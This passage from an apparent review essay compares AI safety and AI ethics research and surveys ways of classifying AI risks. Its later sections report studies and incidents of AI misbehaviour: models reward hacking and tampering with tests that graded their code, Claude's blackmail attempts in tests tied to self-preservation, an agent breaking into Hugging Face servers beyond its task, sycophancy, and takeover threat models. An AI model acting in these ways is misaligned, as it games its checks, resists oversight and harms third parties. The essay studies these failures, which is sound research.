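A more practical argument is that methods may transfer. Roytburg and Miller suggest that auditors who suspect a model of bias could use safety researchers' tools for examining its internal workings. Safety researchers who want a system to follow "human values" could borrow ethics researchers' methods for consulting the people a system affects. But fields can share methods without merging, as medicine and agriculture do with statistics.

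Conflicts between safeguards are a stronger reason to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. This may be because abusive text often names those groups, so a filter learns to treat the names as a sign of toxicity. A team that tested only for toxic language would report a success, while researchers who looked only at bias wouldn't know which change had caused the problem.

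### Risks that make one another worse

Risks with unrelated causes can also interact. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses such interactions to connect everyday harms with existential catastrophes, which cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* view, an existential catastrophe would come from a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for some goal. On the *accumulative* view, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until an otherwise survivable shock caused an irreversible collapse.

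A decisive catastrophe is caused by one very powerful system that can reach almost everything at once, with nothing to slow it down. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary systems each damage only part of society, and the damage becomes dangerous as it spreads and combines.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people no longer trust their governments. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too weak to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

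One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. But most economies recovered, so COVID-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that they become permanent. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring. That may be right, but the theory will be hard to test until researchers can say which measurements would signal danger.

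Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes more specifically how the harms might combine. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact. Bales makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will be much worse together than separately, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. If $H$ is the amount of harm, the second claim is

$$H(1, 2, \dots, n) \gg H(1) + H(2) + \dots + H(n)$$

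where the left side is the harm when all $n$ problems occur together, and the right side adds up what each would do alone.

The main reason to expect this is that different problems use up the same capacity to respond. Suppose a police unit can investigate 1,000 reports of cybercrime a day. Voice-cloning scams produce 800 reports and break-ins by AI agents produce 700. The unit could handle either alone, but together they leave 500 reports a day uninvestigated.

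Bales describes four ways AI could weaken a society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. A weakened society might then let a few people take nearly all power, gradually hand its decisions to AI systems, or fail to stop an AI takeover that it could otherwise have resisted.

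Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. The paper sets aside effects in the other direction, such as AI that improves computer security or an early accident that leads to better rules, so it doesn't estimate how likely a polycrisis is. Some of its evidence has become stronger since Bales finished it in February 2025. It called the hacking abilities of language models "rudimentary", which is no longer accurate after the events of July 2026.

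These arguments support studying AI risks together, but they don't show that the risks are one kind of thing. HIV weakens the immune system, so people who have it are much more likely to fall ill with tuberculosis. Doctors therefore test patients with one disease for the other, and many countries coordinate their programmes against the two. Yet they are still different diseases, one caused by a virus and the other by a bacterium. Bales's argument depends on the harms being distinct, because a single harm would have nothing to interact with.

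AI risks also interact with other risks, since a pandemic or a war would exhaust the same hospitals and governments. If risks that interact should be studied together, AI risk researchers would need to work with epidemiologists and economists at least as much as with other AI researchers.

### Reasons to keep the fields apart

Different AI risks require different evidence. An ethics researcher can often count the people whom a system has already treated unfairly. A safety researcher who studies human extinction has no past cases to count, and so has to argue from theory and from experiments on weaker systems. A reviewer trained in one field might reject good work in the other because it lacks the kind of evidence the reviewer's own field expects. The fields also need different experts, since someone who can find a hidden goal in a model's weights may know nothing about discrimination law.

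Time scales also differ, although less than they used to. A patient who loses nursing care needs a remedy this year, while a plan for controlling superintelligence may matter only later. But safety research is no longer only about the future. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, studied something that had already happened.

Merging could also lead researchers to neglect questions that interest only one side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the communities, but accept that separate communities can pursue ideas that a forced merger would dilute.

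Others worry that the word "safety" covers too much. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Albergotti compares a broad safety agency to a workplace-safety inspectorate that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Such an agency would have too many tasks to do any of them well, Albergotti argues, and a political fight over one could damage work on the rest. Alondra Nelson, a former White House official, replies that "safety" always had a broad meaning at technology companies, and that the people who want to limit it to advanced models are the ones changing its meaning.

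Nelson may be right about the history, but the political worry was realistic. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, the comparison with workplace inspectors supports separate agencies better than separate research, because a university department can study both injuries and discrimination without having to enforce the law on either.

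### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most heated argument for separation is that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics add that the people being harmed often belong to groups that society already treats badly, so delaying action on present harms is unjust as well as unwise.

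Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

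The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms generally didn't fall, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause them rose by 0.18. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, chance alone would produce three or four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so they adjusted for the number of hypotheses. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, too close to the threshold to ignore.

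A third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. It is better evidence than the second because it was larger and each participant rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, includes a fall of up to about 0.2 points. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

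Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors. People seem to think of the two kinds of risk as different subjects, which may be why worrying more about one doesn't reduce worry about the other. This is evidence about how people see the risks, not about whether the risks have common causes.

Extinction may also be a poor way to win the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective.

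Survey answers can't show what happens to money or laws, though. A participant can worry about two risks at once, but a foundation can't spend the same million twice, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction could occur in these areas even if the public's concerns never changed.

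To find out whether research on extinction draws money and attention away from AI ethics, someone would have to follow grants, hearings and appointments over several years and work out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to research on extinction. The critics are right about that donor if the money would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software, but AI ethics has lost nothing if it would have bought malaria nets. Spending on extinction research rises by the same amount in both cases, so even a large rise wouldn't show whether AI ethics had lost funding.

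For now, the evidence favours two fields with some joint projects over a merger, much as heart and kidney specialists run shared clinics for patients with both heart and kidney failure. The most useful joint projects would be on problems that neither field can fully study alone, such as safeguards that interfere with one another, or the combined behaviour of many AI systems that may each be safe alone but not together. Only six of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed outside disengagement discussed this combined behaviour.

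## What would a principled classification of AI risks look like?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers could share a record of what goes wrong even if their fields never merge. But an engineer, a prosecutor and a bank regulator would each want to sort that record differently. A classification can be a tree, a set of facets, a causal network, or a common base from which people draw separate lists, and each design supports different uses.

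In a *tree*, every case has exactly one place, so the totals for the branches add up to the total for the whole. But somebody has to decide which question comes first, and some cases could go on two branches. A stroke, for example, is a blockage or bleed in a blood vessel that damages the brain. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) used to list strokes under diseases of the circulation. Its eleventh edition lists them under diseases of the nervous system, according to *The translation into Portuguese of the 11th International Statistical Classification of Diseases*. Anyone comparing figures for circulatory disease from before and after the move has to allow for it.

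A *facet* is one of several independent questions about the same case, such as who acted or what was harmed. MIT's taxonomy of causes is faceted, and its three questions allow 27 combinations of answers. Facets let a user find, for example, every unintended harm by an agent, even if no one planned for that search. But they don't show how the answers are connected, so a record marked "agent", "unintentional" and "server breached" leaves out why the agent went to the server.

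A *causal network* links hazards, events and harms with arrows. An engineer can follow the arrows to find a step to block, and may notice that two very different incidents share a step. But drawing the arrows requires knowing the causes. METR and OpenAI disagree about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they would draw different arrows, though they could probably fill in most of the facets the same way.

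The remaining design keeps one detailed base and generates a separate list from it for each kind of user. ICD-11 is a well-developed example.

### How ICD-11 serves several users

ICD-10 was a single tree because its main use was in statistics and its designers wanted to avoid double counting. The drawback, according to *Rare diseases in ICD11*, was that a disease that affected several parts of the body had to go in the chapter for one of them, with notes in the other chapters to redirect the reader.

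*Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) describes the replacement. Its base, the *Foundation*, contains about 70,000 concepts, and a concept can have several parents. For instance, stomach cancer is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system.

Statisticians count deaths using working lists, called *linearizations*, which ICD-11's editors derive from the Foundation by choosing one parent for each concept and deciding how much detail to keep. The main list covers statistics on illness and death, and others cover primary care and specialties such as dermatology. A disease can have different parents in different lists, but it has only one place in each list. Software adds categories such as "other specified" so that every case fits somewhere.

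Some diseases are too rare or specific for a given list, or "below the shoreline", as Chute and Çelik describe them. They remain in the Foundation, and *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* notes that the main list counts them in a leftover category. A doctor can also combine codes to add detail, such as the stage and site of a cancer. Because all the lists come from the Foundation, software can translate between them.

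AI incidents could work the same way. In the base, the Hugging Face break-in might belong to three parent categories: computer intrusions, agents that exceed their task, and failures of a proxy objective. It would appear once in a cybersecurity agency's list, under intrusions, and once in a developer's list, under proxy failures, next to sycophancy. Both lists would use the same facts, and anyone could trace the entry from one to the other.

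ICD-11 also shows how much work a base takes. Its designers planned a further layer to define the concepts in formal logic, but they never finished it. Chute and Çelik report formal definitions for a little over 3,000 entities, or about 4% of the Foundation. Doctors had a century of agreed disease names to start from, but there is no such agreement about AI failures. A base for AI risks should therefore probably store incidents and the answers to factual questions about them, and leave the naming of kinds to the lists.

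### Sorting risks by how to manage them

A government may care more about how to handle a risk than about what causes it. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) presents a classification for this purpose, which originated with a German advisory council on the global environment. Its criteria are probability, damage, how uncertain the estimates are, how far the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether it is reversible, how long it would take to appear, and how strongly the public would react.

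Eight criteria, each scored only high or low, would give $2^8 = 256$ classes. Klinke and Renn keep only six classes, each defined by one or more extreme features and named after a figure from Greek myth. *Prometheus unbound*, another account of the scheme, explains that some criteria nearly always go together and that other combinations have few or no real examples.

| Class | Extreme feature | Example | Management |
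|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Disastrous but very unlikely | Nuclear power, dams | Science-based |
| Cyclops | Disastrous, with an uncertain probability | Earthquakes, AIDS when it was new | Science-based, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Probability and damage both uncertain | Sudden shifts in the climate | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible | Some human changes to the environment | Precautionary |
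| Cassandra | Likely and serious, but delayed | Loss of species | Discussion, to build awareness |
| Medusa | Alarming to the public, slight according to most experts | Electromagnetic fields | Discussion, to build trust |

Publicly releasing a powerful model's weights fits the Pandora's box category. Copies spread widely, the developer can't recall them, and the damage may become clear only later. As a precaution before release, the developer could test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since other people will soon remove them.

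An agent that breaks into a power company and cuts off the electricity looks more like a Cyclops. Past blackouts give a fair idea of the damage, but nobody has a reliable figure for the probability. Klinke and Renn would recommend researching that probability and taking some precautions in the meantime.

But the scheme leaves out many of the most common AI harms. Klinke and Renn exclude accidents that each do little harm but together have many victims because the activity is so common, such as car crashes. Biased credit scores and voice-cloning scams are of this type. Their classes also depend on what people know. If researchers established that agents almost never attack power companies, the risk of such an attack would move from Cyclops to Damocles without any change in the agents. This is reasonable in a guide for regulators, but an engineer can't learn about causes from classes that put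 rogue agents and earthquakes together under Cyclops.

### Recent schemes for AI

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) complain that most lists mix up risks, mechanisms and causes. A list may put "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) next to "dataset bias" (a mechanism that leads to harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause). An auditor needs to keep these apart to know what to measure, what to test and what to recommend. The taxonomy, which they developed for the auditing company Eticas, therefore has 70 narrow risks, each with its own list of mechanisms.

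The distinction between mechanisms and causes is hard to maintain. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count dataset bias as a mechanism and unrepresentative training data as a cause, but these can easily be the same thing.

It does help in their main example, the leaking of personal information. In *disclosure*, a model reveals something that a user typed into it, while in *memorisation* it reveals something from its training data. In published results, an early version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas grades the worst of these results, because the average of 45% would hide how quickly the protection fails. It judges memorisation more strictly than disclosure, giving the highest severity score at a rate of 30% instead of 60%, because people whose data a model has memorised may not know that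 they are exposed.

Eticas splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The rule is clear, but it sorts risks by how auditors test for them, so it can group risks that have different causes. Eticas also seems to apply the rule loosely, since it treats leaking as a single risk although disclosure and memorisation need different tests. Its reporting is similar to ICD-11's design, in that auditors write up each finding once, then produce a public summary, a client report and a regulatory submission from the same record.

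*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a causal network that software can read. In AIRO, a *risk source* gives rise to a risk, the risk has a direct *consequence*, and the consequence has an *impact* on people. A *control* can act on any of these. For an insurer's forecasting tool, the source might be a badly chosen target, the consequence a forecast that is too short, and the impact a patient's loss of care. A doctor's review would be a control on the consequence.

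They developed AIRO while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, and worked through seven versions of the text. The main concepts hardly changed, but the number of specific examples kept growing, so they moved the examples into a separate vocabulary called VAIR. AIRO has 56 classes and VAIR has 402. Separating stable concepts from a growing list of examples seems a good idea for any classification of a fast-moving technology.

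VAIR lists 118 purposes for AI systems but only four types of consequence and five of impact. Golpayegani and colleagues tested the scheme on three predictive systems: a hypothetical exam-monitoring tool, Uber's face check for drivers, and VioGén, which Spain uses to assess the risk of domestic violence. An agent would be a harder test because it can respond to a control by trying something else. The control then becomes a cause of the next attempt, which a one-way chain can't represent.

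*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) combines facets with causal pathways. It describes six catastrophic risks, including biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Its seven facets, which it calls dimensions, include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI does damage by succeeding or by failing, and whether one agent or several are involved. Each answer suggests some general measures, such as customer checks when the danger is deliberate misuse. A pathway then traces one scenario from hazard to harm, so people can look for a specific step to block.

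The two descriptions are useful for different purposes. Chin notes that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state has similar dimensions to a weapon of mass destruction but comes about very differently. Screening customers might help against both, but monitoring for new diseases would help only against a biological weapon. The dimensions are also hard to apply consistently. Chin's detailed account of gradual loss of control differs from the summary table on two of the seven dimensions.

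### Symptoms or causes?

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) is organized like a psychiatric manual and lists 32 AI "dysfunctions" on seven axes. Parasitic Hyperempathy, for example, means putting a user's comfort ahead of the truth, and Existential Anxiety means expressing fear of being shut down. Watson and Hessami stress that this is an analogy and that they aren't attributing mental illness to machines.

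The manual says it classifies failures by observable behaviour, but it also requires each dysfunction to have a plausible, distinct cause specific to AI. Since it mostly presumes these causes, it in effect names each symptom and attaches a hypothesis about its cause.

In their pilot study, twelve people read 20 short accounts of real incidents and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Random choices would have produced about 48%, which is higher than one in three because each person's own vote helps decide which answer is most popular. Two participants who considered themselves experts reached a kappa of 0.70. So people can apply the labels fairly consistently, at least when they have only three to choose from.

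But the participants couldn't answer "none of these", even though that was the right answer for some incidents. In one, a caching bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations. In another, in 2012, faulty trading software lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Watson and Hessami exclude simple bugs from their definition of a dysfunction, yet the options for Knight Capital included "Recursive Curse Syndrome" and nothing about ordinary software faults.

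Going beyond analogy would take much more evidence. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out three steps for claiming that a machine's state matches a human psychiatric process. Researchers must show that the machine's history caused the change, rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, and run an experiment for which rival theories of the human process predict different results. A transcript of a chatbot expressing fear of being shut down doesn't complete any of these steps.

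Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, tries to classify by mechanism instead. Two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions tell it to answer even when it is unsure. Rewriting the instructions should help only the second model, so an experiment could test the division. That makes mechanism a better starting point than a list of symptoms. Jeong acknowledges that the evidence is still thin. Only one of the 20 cases rests on a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. One of the five categories, "Stress, Methodology, & Boundary Conditions", also doesn't look like a mechanism.

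### Six cases and five purposes

The table describes six incidents using the same six facets. Five of the incidents have come up before. The other is Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities, which Golpayegani and colleagues say negatively affected certain demographic groups.

| Case | Class | Mechanism | Did anyone intend harm? | Adapts to obstacles? | What was harmed | Who can intervene |
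|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care tool | Predictive | Proxy objective | No | No | Black patients' care | Hospital, toolmaker |
| Face check | Predictive | Probably more errors for some groups | No | No | Drivers' work | Uber |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Generative | Largely a proxy objective | No | Only within a conversation | Users' judgement | OpenAI |
| Cloned voice | Generative | None: the tool worked | Yes | The caller could | Del Mastro's savings | Toolmaker, bank, family |
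| Hugging Face break-in | Agent | Proxy objective | No | Yes | Another company's servers | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| False murder tip | Agent | Open-ended task on live websites | No | Not in this case | Police records | Anthropic, the police |

Five users with different purposes would group these cases as follows.

| User | Facet | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer looking for a cause | Mechanism | Health-care tool, GPT-4o and break-in; the others each alone |
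| Prosecutor | Intent | Cloned voice; all the others |
| Incident-response team | Adaptiveness | Cloned voice and break-in; all the others |
| Official who compensates victims | What was harmed | Health-care tool and face check (people subject to a decision); GPT-4o and cloned voice (people misled); break-in and false tip (outside organisations) |
| Lawmaker assigning duties | Who can intervene | Health-care tool and face check (the institution using the system); GPT-4o, break-in and false tip (the developer); cloned voice (several parties) |

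No two of the six cases fall in the same group for all five users. The health-care tool and the face check come closest, since only the engineer puts them in different groups. The cloned voice is grouped with other cases least often. It never shares a group with the health-care tool, the face check or the false tip, and it shares a group with each of the other two cases only once.

The class of system is a poor guide to how these cases are grouped. The two predictive systems fall in the same group for four users, but the two generative models do so for only one. GPT-4o is grouped more often with the break-in, as it is for the engineer, the prosecutor and the lawmaker.

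Six hand-picked cases can't establish much, and a different set of users would change the counts. But if independent coders filled in the facets for several hundred incidents, researchers could count pairs in the same way. Groupings that held across most purposes would be the best candidates for real kinds, though the others could still be useful in one list.

### Could a classification do harm?

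People may come to treat the names in a list of AI risks as real things, as they have with psychiatric diagnoses. Even reformers can carry old categories into a new scheme. In 2017 a group of psychologists created HiTOP, which replaces psychiatric diagnoses with dimensions, but they built it from the DSM's constructs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reclassifying Psychopathology*. Basing the list on incidents gives some protection, because researchers can re-sort the cases without the old labels. Editors should also be willing to abandon categories. Eticas has retired 25 of its narrow risks and keeps the old identifiers working so that people can still interpret earlier audits.

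Developers might also concentrate on the listed risks and neglect the others. In the leaking example, a company that tested its model only without examples could truthfully report a score of 0%. Varying the tests or keeping them secret makes this harder. Eticas keeps most of its thresholds secret, but this means outsiders can't check the grades. The size of the leftover category would be an easy warning sign to track. If the share of incidents under "other" rose from 5% to 25% in two years, the list would be missing something, perhaps because developers had fixed only what was on it.

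A stranger objection is that a catalogue of AI misbehaviour might help to cause that misbehaviour, because language models learn from text about AI. This would be a version of Hacking's looping effect. The 2025 forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* raises this worry about published descriptions of AI threats.

The post responded to an Anthropic experiment from January 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to *reward hacking*, earning a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. The documents discussed this behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents that described Claude as never reward hacking reduced the rate to 3.5%. One of the other models didn't get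 worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Further training on more realistic tasks removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder ones remained.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic has since blamed Claude's blackmail attempts in tests on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic offered it after the fact.

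In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
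| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of misbehaviour had a small effect that didn't spread to other scenarios. After standard further training, the model given these stories was less misaligned than the ordinary one, although the harm lasted when the researchers added such documents only late in training. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect. The exact figures may not apply to commercial systems, because the researchers tested small models on two-option questions and could do only one training run for each condition.

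How the text presents the behaviour seems to matter too. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a model that learned to reward hack in more than 99% of cases and became misaligned in other ways. A one-line instruction during training saying that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, though the model still reward hacked. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), training models on pictures of weapons and other dangers, paired with neutral questions, made them harder to trick into harmful answers.

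None of this justifies keeping a classification secret. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text in Tice's experiment, a far larger share than any catalogue of risks would. Many of the beneficial documents described an AI system that considered a misaligned action and rejected it, so editors could describe the right conduct alongside each failure. However, Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still need to filter out details such as instructions for evading a monitor.

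### When to merge or split

Editors of a classification should say in advance which results would make them change it. For the categories discussed here, those results might include the following.

- *Merge sycophancy with cheating on tests* if one predicts the other. Suppose researchers took 40 sycophantic models and 40 franker ones of similar ability, and ran them all as agents on tasks where cheating pays. If 24 of the sycophantic models cheated and only 8 of the others did, a joint category would be useful for prediction. If 8 in each group cheated, it wouldn't be.
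- *Split emergent misalignment by its training data* if remedies keep failing to carry over from one kind of data to another, as one did in the model Olmo. The same result in several other models should settle the matter.
- *Split invented facts by cause* if new instructions cure some models and only retraining cures the rest, as Jeong's account predicts.
- *Split proxy failure* if auditors who have studied the Hugging Face break-in find no more faults in forecasting tools than auditors who haven't. Forecasts with a badly chosen target would then go in one category, and systems that learn to satisfy a scorer in another.
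- *Merge any two categories that coders can't tell apart*, such as "conflicting goals" and "lack of robustness", if independent coders separate them no better than chance would. Editors could divide them again once somebody finds a test that distinguishes them.

Each of these decisions would change a working list but not the incident records, so the editors could reverse it if later experiments gave the opposite result.
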